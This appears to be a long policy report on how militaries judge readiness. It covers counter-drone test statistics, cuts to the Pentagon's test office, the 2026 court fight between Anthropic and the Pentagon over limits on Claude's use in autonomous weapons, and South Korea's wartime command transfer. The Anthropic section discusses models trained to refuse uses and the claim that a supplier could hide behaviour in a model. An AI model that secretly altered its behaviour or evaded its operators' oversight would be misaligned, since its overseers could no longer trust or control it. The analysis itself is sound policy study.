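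Hegseth is right that delay does harm, and a test that rejects a good gun 78 per cent of the time shows how great the harm can be. There is also some evidence that slow or confused procedures do harm. Task & Purpose's *Pentagon gives base commanders more control on countering drones* describes an inspector general's report on ten sites where drones had intruded. Several lacked the legal designation that would have let them respond fully, and their leaders were confused about which sites had it. This supports clearer rules rather than fewer trials, because nothing in it suggests that excessive testing left the bases defenceless.

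A 30-day deadline works better when an approval is waiting for a signature than when it is waiting for test results. An official who is waiting for the last 100 trials would have to give an interim approval, refuse and explain why, or let the requester take the matter to Hegseth's office. An official who expects a call from that office may settle for the trials already completed, even though escalation does not oblige anyone to approve the system.

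### Reusing results and approving for now

Reusing earlier test data could shorten tests more than any deadline. If three services each run 100 trials of the same gun without a failure, none has enough evidence alone for a one per cent limit, but their 300 trials together are enough. The task force will keep a shared store of technical data and hazard assessments for safety reviews. ExecutiveGov reports that the task force also adopted standard guidelines for testing counter-drone technology in March, which should make results easier to combine.

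Pooling trial results works only if the trials tested the same version of the system in similar conditions and the services report failures as well as successes. Sharing approvals is riskier than sharing data, because an approval based on 30 trials looks the same to another base as one based on 300. If ten bases copy an approval, they have no more evidence than the first base had.

The memo also stops services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". This makes sense for cosmetic changes such as new paint, but officials may be unable to tell whether retraining a gun's model creates a new risk until they have tested it. The rule could therefore prevent the review that would reveal the risk. Officials could avoid this by treating every retrained model as a new configuration until at least a replay of old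 recordings suggests that it creates no new risk.

Interim approvals, which can have a time limit or conditions, are probably the best idea in the memo. Its standard of "low or manageable risk" needs a number, which a short test can provide. Thirty trials without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about ten per cent. That limit is far too high for automatic fire near friendly aircraft, but it could be acceptable for a gun that waits for a person to approve each shot, if that person can check the target independently.

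The base could then use the interim period to collect the missing evidence. The gun would track every passing aircraft and record whether it would have fired, while a person decided whether to fire. With 20 aircraft a day, it would complete 299 trials in 15 days. These trials would have the same weaknesses as any test on routine traffic, and they would reveal little about missed drones unless the base also flew some of its own. Even so, the commander would have much better evidence after two weeks than on the first day.

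The expiry date matters as much as the conditions. The approval should lapse if the gun's record is poor or nobody has looked at it. If officials renew the approval routinely, the base in effect has a permanent approval based on 30 trials.

### The office that checks the tests

Reuse and interim approvals depend on someone who can tell good test results from bad ones. For the largest American programmes, that person is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees weapons tests in realistic combat conditions. Congress created the post in 1983 after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office to Hegseth (2026). The director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress.

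The services have their own test teams, so a smaller office does not necessarily mean fewer trials. The office mainly contributes an independent judgment of whether the trials were the right ones. Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025) reports that the director must by law approve test plans and report results for programmes with research costs above $525 million in 2020 dollars or expected procurement costs above $3 billion. Many counter-drone systems probably cost much less. The office can oversee smaller programmes too, but then it matters more whether it has the staff.

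In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. Global Defence Technology reports that he later told senators duplicated decision-making had caused "years and years of delays". Unnamed sources told Defense News that the office's plan to oversee Golden Dome, Trump's missile defence project, also contributed to the decision. Hegseth denied that his concerns were specific to that project.

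GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year. But Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that some left the list because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled.

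Two of the findings apply directly to counter-drone weapons. The staff said they had gaps in their knowledge of electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that many of these weapons use. The office also oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on an acquisition route meant to get new equipment to troops quickly, and staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests. The auditors found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case of this happening.

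The Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds in 2027, which needs the agreement of Congress. Congress has already required the defence secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. In January 2026 congressional negotiators praised the office in a statement that Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Boost Key Pentagon Test Office Slashed by Hegseth* (2026) describes as not legally binding. The Senate's defence spending bill for 2027 was still a committee draft in mid-November.

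The memo and the cut both follow from a principle that Hegseth stated in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This can be a good trade when a base has no defence and a person will approve every shot. But acquisition risk becomes operational risk once a system is in use. If officials approve a gun that fails five per cent of the time, the troops and aircraft near it are exposed to that risk every time the crew switches it to automatic mode.

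Faster approvals also make independent checks more valuable. When many bases rely on the same trial instead of each running its own, a badly designed trial misleads all of their commanders rather than one. The office best placed to notice the flaw now has fewer staff. The savings are small, at $300 million, or about 0.02 per cent of the $1.5 trillion budget that the Pentagon proposed for 2027.

The public can also check less, because the office removed its annual reports from public view in 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) cites an official's explanation that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That is a reasonable argument for withholding details that would help an enemy beat a particular weapon, but a weaker one for withholding whole reports, including old ones that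 any adversary could have copied years ago.

Involving testers earlier could save time without lowering the standard. In slides on an earlier audit, GAO recommended that testers help shape a programme's acquisition strategy and that tests proceed in stages as the design develops, starting before the weapon is finished. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026, according to Senator Warren's office, neither the Pentagon nor the services had addressed any of them.

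## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over who judges reliability

Military testers and senior officials normally judge whether a weapon is ready. In 2026 the American AI company Anthropic got into a legal fight with the Pentagon after insisting on a say in that judgment. Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model, which learns patterns from huge amounts of text and can write, analyse and, when connected to other software, carry out tasks by itself. The company would supply Claude for most military work but not for lethal autonomous warfare, which it thought Claude could not yet carry out reliably. It also refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon replied that a supplier does not get to decide how the military lawfully uses its product.

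### How a contract term became an ultimatum

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by Judge Rita Lin on 27 August, contains most of the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its usage policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not the two prohibited uses. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

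That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth extended the demand to all AI suppliers in a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. He instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services, and in the same subsection he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

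Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote on 15 January that the company's proposals came from knowing its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

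Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* describes the supply chain risk label as traditionally associated with foreign adversaries.

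Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

### The measures against Anthropic

The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed him to order this. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

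Michael gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic's witnesses explained that it could not, because a deployed model does not change by itself and the company cannot reach it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asks it. The usage policy was only a contractual promise that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, so if the Pentagon had connected Claude Gov to a weapon, only the Pentagon could have disconnected it.

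The government did not dispute this evidence. It argued that Anthropic might hide unwanted behaviour in a future version, though the government controlled when it adopted new versions. Lin thought the government's stated reasons were a pretext, partly because Michael emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say "we are very close here" on a contract.

Michael had also been the Pentagon's negotiator. Pentagon regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did so on the grounds that his office had taken over such work for AI. His office is also one of the three that must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. Someone negotiating to get a product without restrictions is poorly placed to certify that its supplier is a threat, as a supplier is to certify its own product.

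### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 defence procurement law (Section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
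| Ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| View of Anthropic's limits | Openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage | Training Claude to refuse tasks is manipulation, whatever the motive |

Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. But she did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's terms, and both sides agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. The ruling protects a company from unlawful punishment for refusing to allow a use of its model and saying why, but it does not let the company decide how the military uses another supplier's model.

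The appeals court was much more deferential from the start. When it declined to suspend the designation in April, it weighed financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions", but that its manipulation of Claude was a "certainty" because the company deliberately trained it to refuse certain uses (quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*, 2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that the law concerns what a supplier does to a product's function, not why.

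Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, an article carried by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to other threats.

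The majority's reading could cover ordinary safety features. Suppose a manufacturer trains a targeting model to decline whenever it cannot tell a truck from an ambulance. The manufacturer has deliberately changed what the model will do, and on this reading its reasons don't matter, however good they are. The Pentagon would presumably welcome that limit rather than call it a risk. Whether a design counted as a supply chain risk would then depend on the Pentagon's approval, not on the quality of the safety feature.

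Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

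### Why the maker might be right to refuse

Anthropic trained Claude and has seen it fail in ways that a buyer may not have thought to look for. The Pentagon tests each new version before approving it for operations. Its testers and outside cloud companies give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with those of people and earlier baselines. These tests could show whether Claude summarises intelligence reports well, but they would be much weaker evidence of how often it would pick the wrong vehicle in a smoky town where signals are jammed. Verifying even a one per cent limit on such errors would take hundreds of trials in those conditions.

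Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, told Schneider that Anthropic was probably right about the limits of large language models in such weapons. He added that the Pentagon was not using them this way and "wasn't talking about doing it", and he considered the confrontation needless.

A refusal to sell is also somewhat credible because it is expensive, and suppliers usually have an incentive to promise that their product works. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. However, Anthropic benefits from a reputation for caution, so its refusal was not purely a sacrifice.

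A refusal also need not stop the operation. If Anthropic won't supply a model for an autonomous drone, the Pentagon can use another company's model, build its own, or use a weapon without one. Because Anthropic has many competitors, it can block little beyond the use of its own product. This argument would be weaker if Anthropic were the only possible supplier.

However, knowing Claude is not enough to judge a finished weapon, because a drone's reliability also depends on its camera, its orders, the traffic around it and the enemy's decoys. Patriot's missile criteria failed in 2003 because they did not fit the theatre, which a programmer far from Kuwait could hardly have judged. Anthropic also cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov. It is well placed to say that nobody has shown Claude to be reliable enough for a weapon, but less able to judge whether a weapon built around Claude could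 be reliable enough.

### Why the government might be right to insist

Voters can remove a president, Congress can question a defence secretary, and courts can review what both have done, but none of them chose Amodei. If a company can forbid a lawful military operation because its executives disapprove, it has some of a government's power without having to answer for it, even if the executives' judgment is good.

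Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a prohibited use. A ship's crew with 12 seconds to decide would not have time for such a call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any role in operations beyond its usage policies, and Amodei has said that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic meant a call about a type of use and Michael imagined one about a particular attack. In either case, the contract would have needed to settle exceptions well before anyone came under attack.

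An episode during an overseas operation added to the Pentagon's distrust. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, in a comment to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude. RedState reports that media accounts identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. It is unclear whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's performance. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection, and nobody at the company tried to stop Claude's use. But an officer who relies on a supplier could reasonably want to know in advance whether it might later refuse over such concerns.

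The prohibited use was also hard to define. Horowitz told Schneider that nobody knows what Anthropic means by "fully autonomous weapons". The phrase might cover a gun that defends a ship in automatic mode, or headquarters software that selects trucks for drones to hit, or it might cover neither. A commander who wrongly guessed that a use was allowed would breach the contract. If a command system combined models from five companies, each with its own list of prohibited uses, the commander could do only what all five lists allowed, and would need a lawyer to work out what that was.

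These are good reasons for the government to have the last word on how it fights, but they don't justify compelling a company to sell or barring it from unrelated business when it declines. They also don't show that the government will judge reliability well. The term "any lawful use" lets the government decide how to use a model but sets no standard for the model's performance. Signing such a contract would not by itself have put Claude into a weapon, because Directive 3000.09 would still have applied, but the Pentagon writes that directive.

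The government's argument about hidden changes also helps Anthropic a little. If testers might miss behaviour that a supplier planted on purpose, they might also miss an unintended fault. By the end of the California case, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which is a reason for caution about letting any company's model choose targets.

### Reliable in what sense

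The two sides meant different things by "reliable." The Pentagon considers a model unreliable if it might refuse a lawful order, while Anthropic considers it unreliable if it might carry out an order and kill the wrong people. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a mild version of the refusal problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts and Anthropic had to help fix it.

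Suppose testers show a targeting model 900 enemy trucks and 100 ambulances. It declines to attack 45 of the trucks and attacks two of the ambulances. The Pentagon would object that the model refused to attack five per cent of the trucks, while Anthropic would object that it attacked two per cent of the ambulances. A more cautious model would probably attack fewer ambulances but refuse to attack more trucks. Testers can measure both rates, and the two sides could have negotiated a limit for each.

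In Lin's account of the emails, the meeting and the legal arguments, neither side proposes a maximum failure rate, a number of trials or a set of conditions for testing. Anthropic used the word "reliably" and the Pentagon used "lawful", and each side would have interpreted its own term. The government filed the emails on the public docket, so they could contain a figure, but none played a visible part in the case.

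Horowitz thinks autonomous weapons are ready when they are "as good as or better than existing weapon systems", a standard that would at least be testable. To apply it, officials would have to choose which existing weapon to compare against and decide which errors count. An AI-guided munition might hit more tanks than an unguided one but also more buses. Horowitz also argues that militaries have strong incentives to get this right because nobody wants a weapon that fails, but that incentive is weaker when the failure is hitting bystanders than when it is missing the enemy.

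A threshold might also have shown whether the real disagreement was about reliability. Amodei referred to "today's technology", which implies that Anthropic could change its mind as models improve. But the company also told the court that dropping its limits would "contradict our deeply held values", and in a January 2026 essay Amodei called for "bright red lines" on autonomous weapons and surveillance. A good enough test result should end Anthropic's objection if it concerns only Claude's error rate, but not if the company also objects to giving governments such weapons at all. In that case, the Pentagon would be right to see a policy disagreement behind the technical one. The dispute over the surveillance limit was partly about policy from the beginning, since Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible.

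### NSPM-11's clauses on suppliers

NSPM-11, Trump's June memorandum, turned the Pentagon's position into policy for suppliers in general. It bars them from disabling or degrading AI systems without government approval and orders agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly violate the policy.

The bar on disabling systems is reasonable. Troops should not discover during a battle that a company has switched off their software, and Anthropic gave evidence that it could not do this to Claude Gov anyway. "Degrading" is harder to define. If a company retrains a model so that it hits fewer ambulances but also fewer trucks, an officer who judges it by the number of trucks hit could call the new version degraded. Requiring approval at least means that someone in government has to examine the tradeoff before accepting it.

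The clause on ending contracts is also open to interpretation. A firm that twice cuts off a deployed system has plainly violated the policy, but it is less clear whether a firm violates it by twice declining a proposed use before signing anything, or by twice warning customers that a model is failing. If officials treated warnings as obstruction, suppliers would learn not to report faults, and the government would lose information it needs for its own decision. The clause would be safer if agencies stated that declining a use in advance or reporting a defect does not violate the policy.

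### What other laboratories accepted

Hegseth's January memorandum applied to all AI contracts, so Anthropic's competitors faced the same demand. Hegseth told Anthropic that those companies had not raised the same concerns. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff. He was writing about a competitor on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer, so his opinion should carry somewhat less weight.

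A safety layer is a technical check on what a model does, while Anthropic's restriction was a contractual limit on what the customer may do. This difference matters in deciding who judges readiness. A technical check can work without anyone at the company knowing about a secret operation, but the customer has to know exactly what it blocks. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, a check that the Pentagon had not accepted might count as manipulation.

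OpenAI and Google accepted the Pentagon's terms, but some of their employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Still, if several laboratories can supply comparable models and only one declines a use, its refusal affects who supplies the model more than whether the military gets one, and the work may even go to the company with the fewest doubts about that use.

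### Dividing the decision

A supplier could be required to disclose what it knows about a model's reliability without having the right to refuse the model's use in a weapon. Before a model went into a weapon, its maker would give the Pentagon all relevant test results, including failures, and a signed opinion on whether the model was ready. Officials could overrule the opinion but would have to record why. This would use the maker's knowledge and leave the decision with people who answer to the public. But a company that must report every bad result may prefer not to run the test, so the contract would also have to specify the tests. Someone in government must also be able to understand the results, and the Pentagon's main test office has lost most of its staff posts.

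Another possibility is a contract that forbids autonomous attacks until the model passes a stated test, run by a body that neither side controls, and permits them afterwards. Anthropic would help write the condition but could not change its mind once the model had met it. This suits a dispute about reliability better than disclosure does, because both sides must say what result would persuade them. It would not resolve an objection in principle to autonomous attacks, and the Pentagon might still dislike giving a supplier any say in the condition.

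The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Reports of near misses could warn other users of the same model. But a company that cannot see how the military uses its product will not know about most incidents unless the military reports them, so the military would also need a duty to report incidents to its suppliers.

None of these arrangements would force an unwilling company to sell. A contract could let the supplier withdraw from future work after, say, six months' notice, while the military kept using the version it already had. That would protect troops from suddenly losing software and spare the company from building weapons it considers unsafe. Amodei's offer to help the Pentagon change suppliers was similar, and Trump's order also allowed six months for the change.

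## South Korea's wartime command: nearly twenty years of planning for a transfer

If war broke out in Korea today, an American general would direct the South Korean and American forces assigned to a combined headquarters. The two governments have agreed that a South Korean general should eventually take over that job. Although this transfer is between human commanders, it is useful for thinking about autonomous weapons because it is a long and well-documented attempt by allies to make a military transfer depend on readiness. Unlike Anthropic and the Pentagon, which argued about reliability without a shared standard, South Korea and the United States have had agreed conditions for more than a decade, yet they still disagree about whether South Korea has met them.

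### Who holds wartime control

South Korea placed its forces under the American-led United Nations Command during the Korean War of 1950–53. In 1978 control passed to the Combined Forces Command (CFC), a joint South Korean and American headquarters led by an American general. South Korea regained peacetime control in 1994, but the American general would still take command in a war, according to The Korea Herald's *Defense Ministry holds 1st evaluation meeting on wartime OPCON transition*.

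General Xavier Brunson now leads the CFC. According to his *Statement of General Xavier T. Brunson* (2026) to the US Senate, he also heads the United Nations Command and US Forces Korea, the American troops stationed in the country. The current plan would transfer only operational control (OPCON), the authority to direct the forces. The CFC would remain, with a South Korean four-star general in command and an American general as deputy.

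### From dates to conditions

In February 2007, under President Roh Moo-hyun, the two governments agreed that South Korea would take over wartime command in April 2012. They planned to dissolve the CFC and run two separate commands, with the American one supporting the Korean one, according to The Korea Times' *Korea, US float 'parallel' combined command structure after OPCON transition* (2026). In March 2010, an explosion sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* and killed 46 sailors. Investigators blamed a North Korean torpedo. In June 2010, the two governments postponed the transfer to December 2015.

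In October 2014 the allies also abandoned the 2015 date, replacing it with conditions because North Korea's nuclear and missile threat had grown, according to 조, in *미 전쟁부, 전작권 전환에 “합의된 조건 충족이 우선”*, an article from the Korean service of the American broadcaster VOA. In 2018 they changed their plan for the CFC, which would continue under a Korean commander instead of being dissolved.

### The three conditions

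The allies settled the details in 2015 in the Conditions-based OPCON Transition Plan. Its three conditions differ considerably in how measurable they are.

| Condition | What assessors can measure | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea has the military capabilities to lead the combined defence | Whether the units, equipment and data links exist, and how well a headquarters performs in exercises | Whether it would perform as well in a war |
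| The allies can counter North Korea's nuclear and missile threats | Numbers of interceptors, the altitudes they cover and their test results | How large an attack to prepare for, and how many missiles may get through |
| The security environment suits a stable transfer | Very little, though anyone can count missile tests | Nearly everything |

Some of the capabilities are easy to check. The future CFC needs six component commands, and South Korea plans to make the last two permanent within two years, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Defense Ministry reaffirms push to set Opcon transition timeline by year-end*. Brunson also wants the two forces to show that they can share data in real time and pass targets from sensors to weapons (The Korea Times' *USFK commander reaffirms commitment to 'conditions-based' OPCON transfer* (2026)), and an exercise can measure how long that takes.

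It is less clear whose missile defences count. The wording in the table follows The Korea Times' *Korea seeks to complete key OPCON verification, set transfer year by Dec* (2026), which says the allies must be able to counter the threat. Other accounts say South Korea's own forces must be able to do this. American interceptors in South Korea help to meet the condition if the alliance's combined strength counts, but the standard is much higher if only South Korean equipment does.

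The condition about the security environment depends almost entirely on judgment, and the two sides draw opposite conclusions from similar facts. In *靑 “北 집속탄? 韓 20년 전에 개발”…전작권엔 “전·평시 나누면 모호”* (최, 2026), a South Korean deputy national security adviser cites changes in the world order as a reason to go ahead with the transfer. Brunson cites North Korea's latest missile launches as a reason for caution. South Korea cannot meet this condition by buying equipment or training officers, and North Korea can make it harder to meet at any time by testing another missile. Similarly, if a drone changes its behaviour when it loses its link, an enemy with a jammer can trigger that change.

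### Who assesses and who certifies

The allies assess the future headquarters in three stages: initial operational capability, full operational capability and full mission capability. They verified the first in 2019. Full operational capability means that a Korean-led command can carry out its wartime missions. The allies assessed it in 2022 and again in 2026, and are still working on it.

Much of the evidence comes from two annual exercises, Freedom Shield in March and Ulchi Freedom Shield in August. Freedom Shield is a command-post exercise, in which headquarters staff fight a simulated war without moving most of the troops. KBS World's *Korsel dan AS Targetkan Pengalihan Kendali Operasional Masa Perang pada 2028* links the 2026 Freedom Shield to the verification. The Korea Times' *Korea seeks to set OPCON transfer timeline at October security talks* (2026) cites a South Korean official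 as saying that assessors also gather evidence throughout the year.

The results go to the two defence ministers at their annual Security Consultative Meeting. If the ministers approve the assessment of full operational capability, they certify that stage and recommend a target year to their presidents, who make the final decision on timing. The full mission capability stage would still remain, and the presidents would set a more exact date only at that stage.

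The two ministers therefore give the formal certification, and either can block the transfer. But they rely on military assessments, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *'Washington is moving the goalposts'* calls US Forces Korea the "gatekeeper" of the process. The commander of US Forces Korea has an interest in the result, because the transfer would take the top post in the CFC from an American and put American troops under a foreign general. South Korea's defence ministry also has an interest, because President Lee Jae Myung campaigned on regaining wartime control, and his first defence minister called 2026 the first year of reclaiming it. There were no Americans among the roughly 170 people who attended the ministry's own evaluation meeting early that year.

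Brunson has a stake in the transfer, but his assessment could still be right. He knows the command better than almost anyone and would have to fight alongside whoever took it over, so he has good reason to care about readiness as well as rank. Nobody outside the process can tell which concern is shaping his judgement. South Korea's defence minister, Kang Shin-chul, described the assessment as part "science" and part "art". His spokesperson said that assessors combine quantitative and qualitative factors, but would not say how, because the method is an alliance secret (OhmyNews' *전작권 전환 조건 논란에 국방부 대변인 "골대 계속 옮기면 영원히 못해"*).

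### The dispute over high-altitude missile defence

In July 2026 a disagreement between the allies became public. The Korea Herald's *Seoul’s lack of high-altitude missile defense divides allies in OPCON transfer talks*, which relies on unnamed officials, reports that they differed over whether they could name a target year for the transfer before South Korea had its own defence against missiles at altitudes of roughly 50 to 150 kilometres. South Korea depends substantially on THAAD, an American system, at those altitudes. Its own interceptor, the L-SAM, finished development in 2024 and went into mass production in 2025, and the first units are due to deploy in 2027.

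American officials reportedly insist that South Korea deploy the L-SAM and prove that it works before the allies name a year for the transfer. South Korean officials reply that naming a year does not transfer command, so they could deploy and verify the system between the announcement and the handover.

Both arguments have some merit. A production line does not show that crews can shoot down a missile, but a target year is only a plan, and plans are normally judged on whether their schedule is credible. Under the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons, plans are mostly sufficient at the first review, and test results are required only at the second. The Americans are in effect requiring test results for a decision made at the planning stage. They may fear that a public date would become politically hard to move, though the allies abandoned both of their earlier dates with little apparent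 difficulty.

Some South Koreans suspect that this amounts to a new condition. The newspaper's Korean version, *전작권 전환, 한미 간 남은 이견은 ‘고고도 방어’*, mentions speculation that the United States now judges South Korea's independent missile defence more strictly than before. One of the conditions has always concerned North Korea's missiles. The demand to field a particular layer before naming a year may be new, but the benchmarks that would settle the question are secret. One official also warned against assuming that the L-SAM was the whole problem, since the Americans might be assessing everything from detecting a missile to linking the two countries' systems.

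In April, Brunson confirmed that the United States was shipping some THAAD interceptors from South Korea to the Middle East, though he expected the launch systems to stay (Davenport 2026, *U.S. Moves Missile Defenses to Middle East*). If the condition counts the alliance's combined defences, the United States can make it harder to meet by moving its own missiles. The shipment also strengthens the military case for South Korea to have its own interceptors, whoever commands them.

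### Passing in 2025 and failing in 2026

By autumn the argument had spread beyond missile defence. Military sources told Korea JoongAng Daily that American assessors had judged in 2026 that South Korea did not meet several benchmarks they had cleared a year earlier. The Americans reportedly think some criteria must be checked every year because warfare changes. South Korean officials want the earlier passes to stand, and on that basis they say they have met the requirements for full operational capability.

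The sources said the Americans were particularly worried about command and control. The Americans want the Korean commander to be able to operate advanced American command systems directly, and they consider it very important to use AI to analyse and process targets. Some experts told the newspaper that requiring South Korea to match the world's most technologically advanced military would make the transfer practically impossible.

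On 14 October Brunson seemed to confirm that the test had changed. He told a forum in Washington that "conditions have changed" and "we have new standards which we have to uphold", according to The Korea Times' *USFK chief says 'conditions have changed' while stressing OPCON transfer requirements* (2026). The South Korean spokesperson replied the next day, in what she called a personal capacity, that the transfer could never happen if the goalposts kept moving.

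The American denial came on 20 October, when a senior US official said the requirements remained unchanged, although the threat was evolving faster than ever (The Korea Times' *US cites evolving 'threat environment' amid debate over OPCON transition* (2026)). The denial was general, and no American official appears to have publicly addressed the claim about missile defence. VOA's *US says wartime command transfer to South Korea remains conditions based* notes that the Pentagon also did not say whether the formal criteria had been revised.

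Brunson and the senior official could both have been telling the truth. The three conditions are general and their wording has not changed, but benchmarks specify what phrases such as "able to counter" and "capabilities to lead" require. If assessors raise those benchmarks, South Korea faces a harder test, even though American officials can accurately say that the conditions are the same.

The rule on old passes can determine whether South Korea ever meets all the benchmarks. Suppose there are 60, of which it has met 50, and each year it meets half of those outstanding. If passes are permanent, the number outstanding falls from ten to five and then to two or three, and South Korea finishes in about four years. Now suppose that each year a tenth of the benchmarks it has met lapse and must be met again. South Korea meets five of the ten outstanding, but five of the 50 it had already met lapse,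 so ten are still outstanding at the end of the year, and at this pace it never finishes.

Permanent passes are also flawed, because after four years about 17 of the original 50 would rest on outdated standards, and the allies would be certifying a headquarters for a war that nobody expected any more. The real numbers are unknown, and South Korea might improve faster than the standards rise. The allies could have avoided some of this quarrel by agreeing at the start how long a pass lasts and who may raise a benchmark.

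### No certification in 2026

At their November 2025 meeting, the defence ministers agreed to seek certification of full operational capability in 2026. The allies completed the assessment during Ulchi Freedom Shield in August, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul expects substantive progress on OPCON transfer at early 2027 defense talks* (2026), but by early December they had not certified the stage or agreed on a target year.

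The ministers have not held their annual meeting either. They expected to hold it in October, then in November or December, and on 28 October they postponed it to early 2027. It will be the first since 1998 to slip past the end of the year. Officials blamed scheduling, but the postponement also spared the two governments from announcing that they disagreed. Kang and US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did meet in the Philippines that day, and their statement promised a "timely" transfer, where earlier ones had promised to "expedite" it (The Korea Times' *Korea seeks 'top-down' approach with US for breakthrough in OPCON transfer* (2026)). Kang's ministry insisted that the new word did not mean a delay.

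The two men plan to meet again in Washington in December and to reach a final decision at the postponed annual meeting. Normally officers work out an agreement and the ministers then approve it. This time the ministers intend to set a direction first, based on what both militaries report. That may break the deadlock, but it makes it harder to tell whether a later certificate reflects readiness or a bargain between the ministers.

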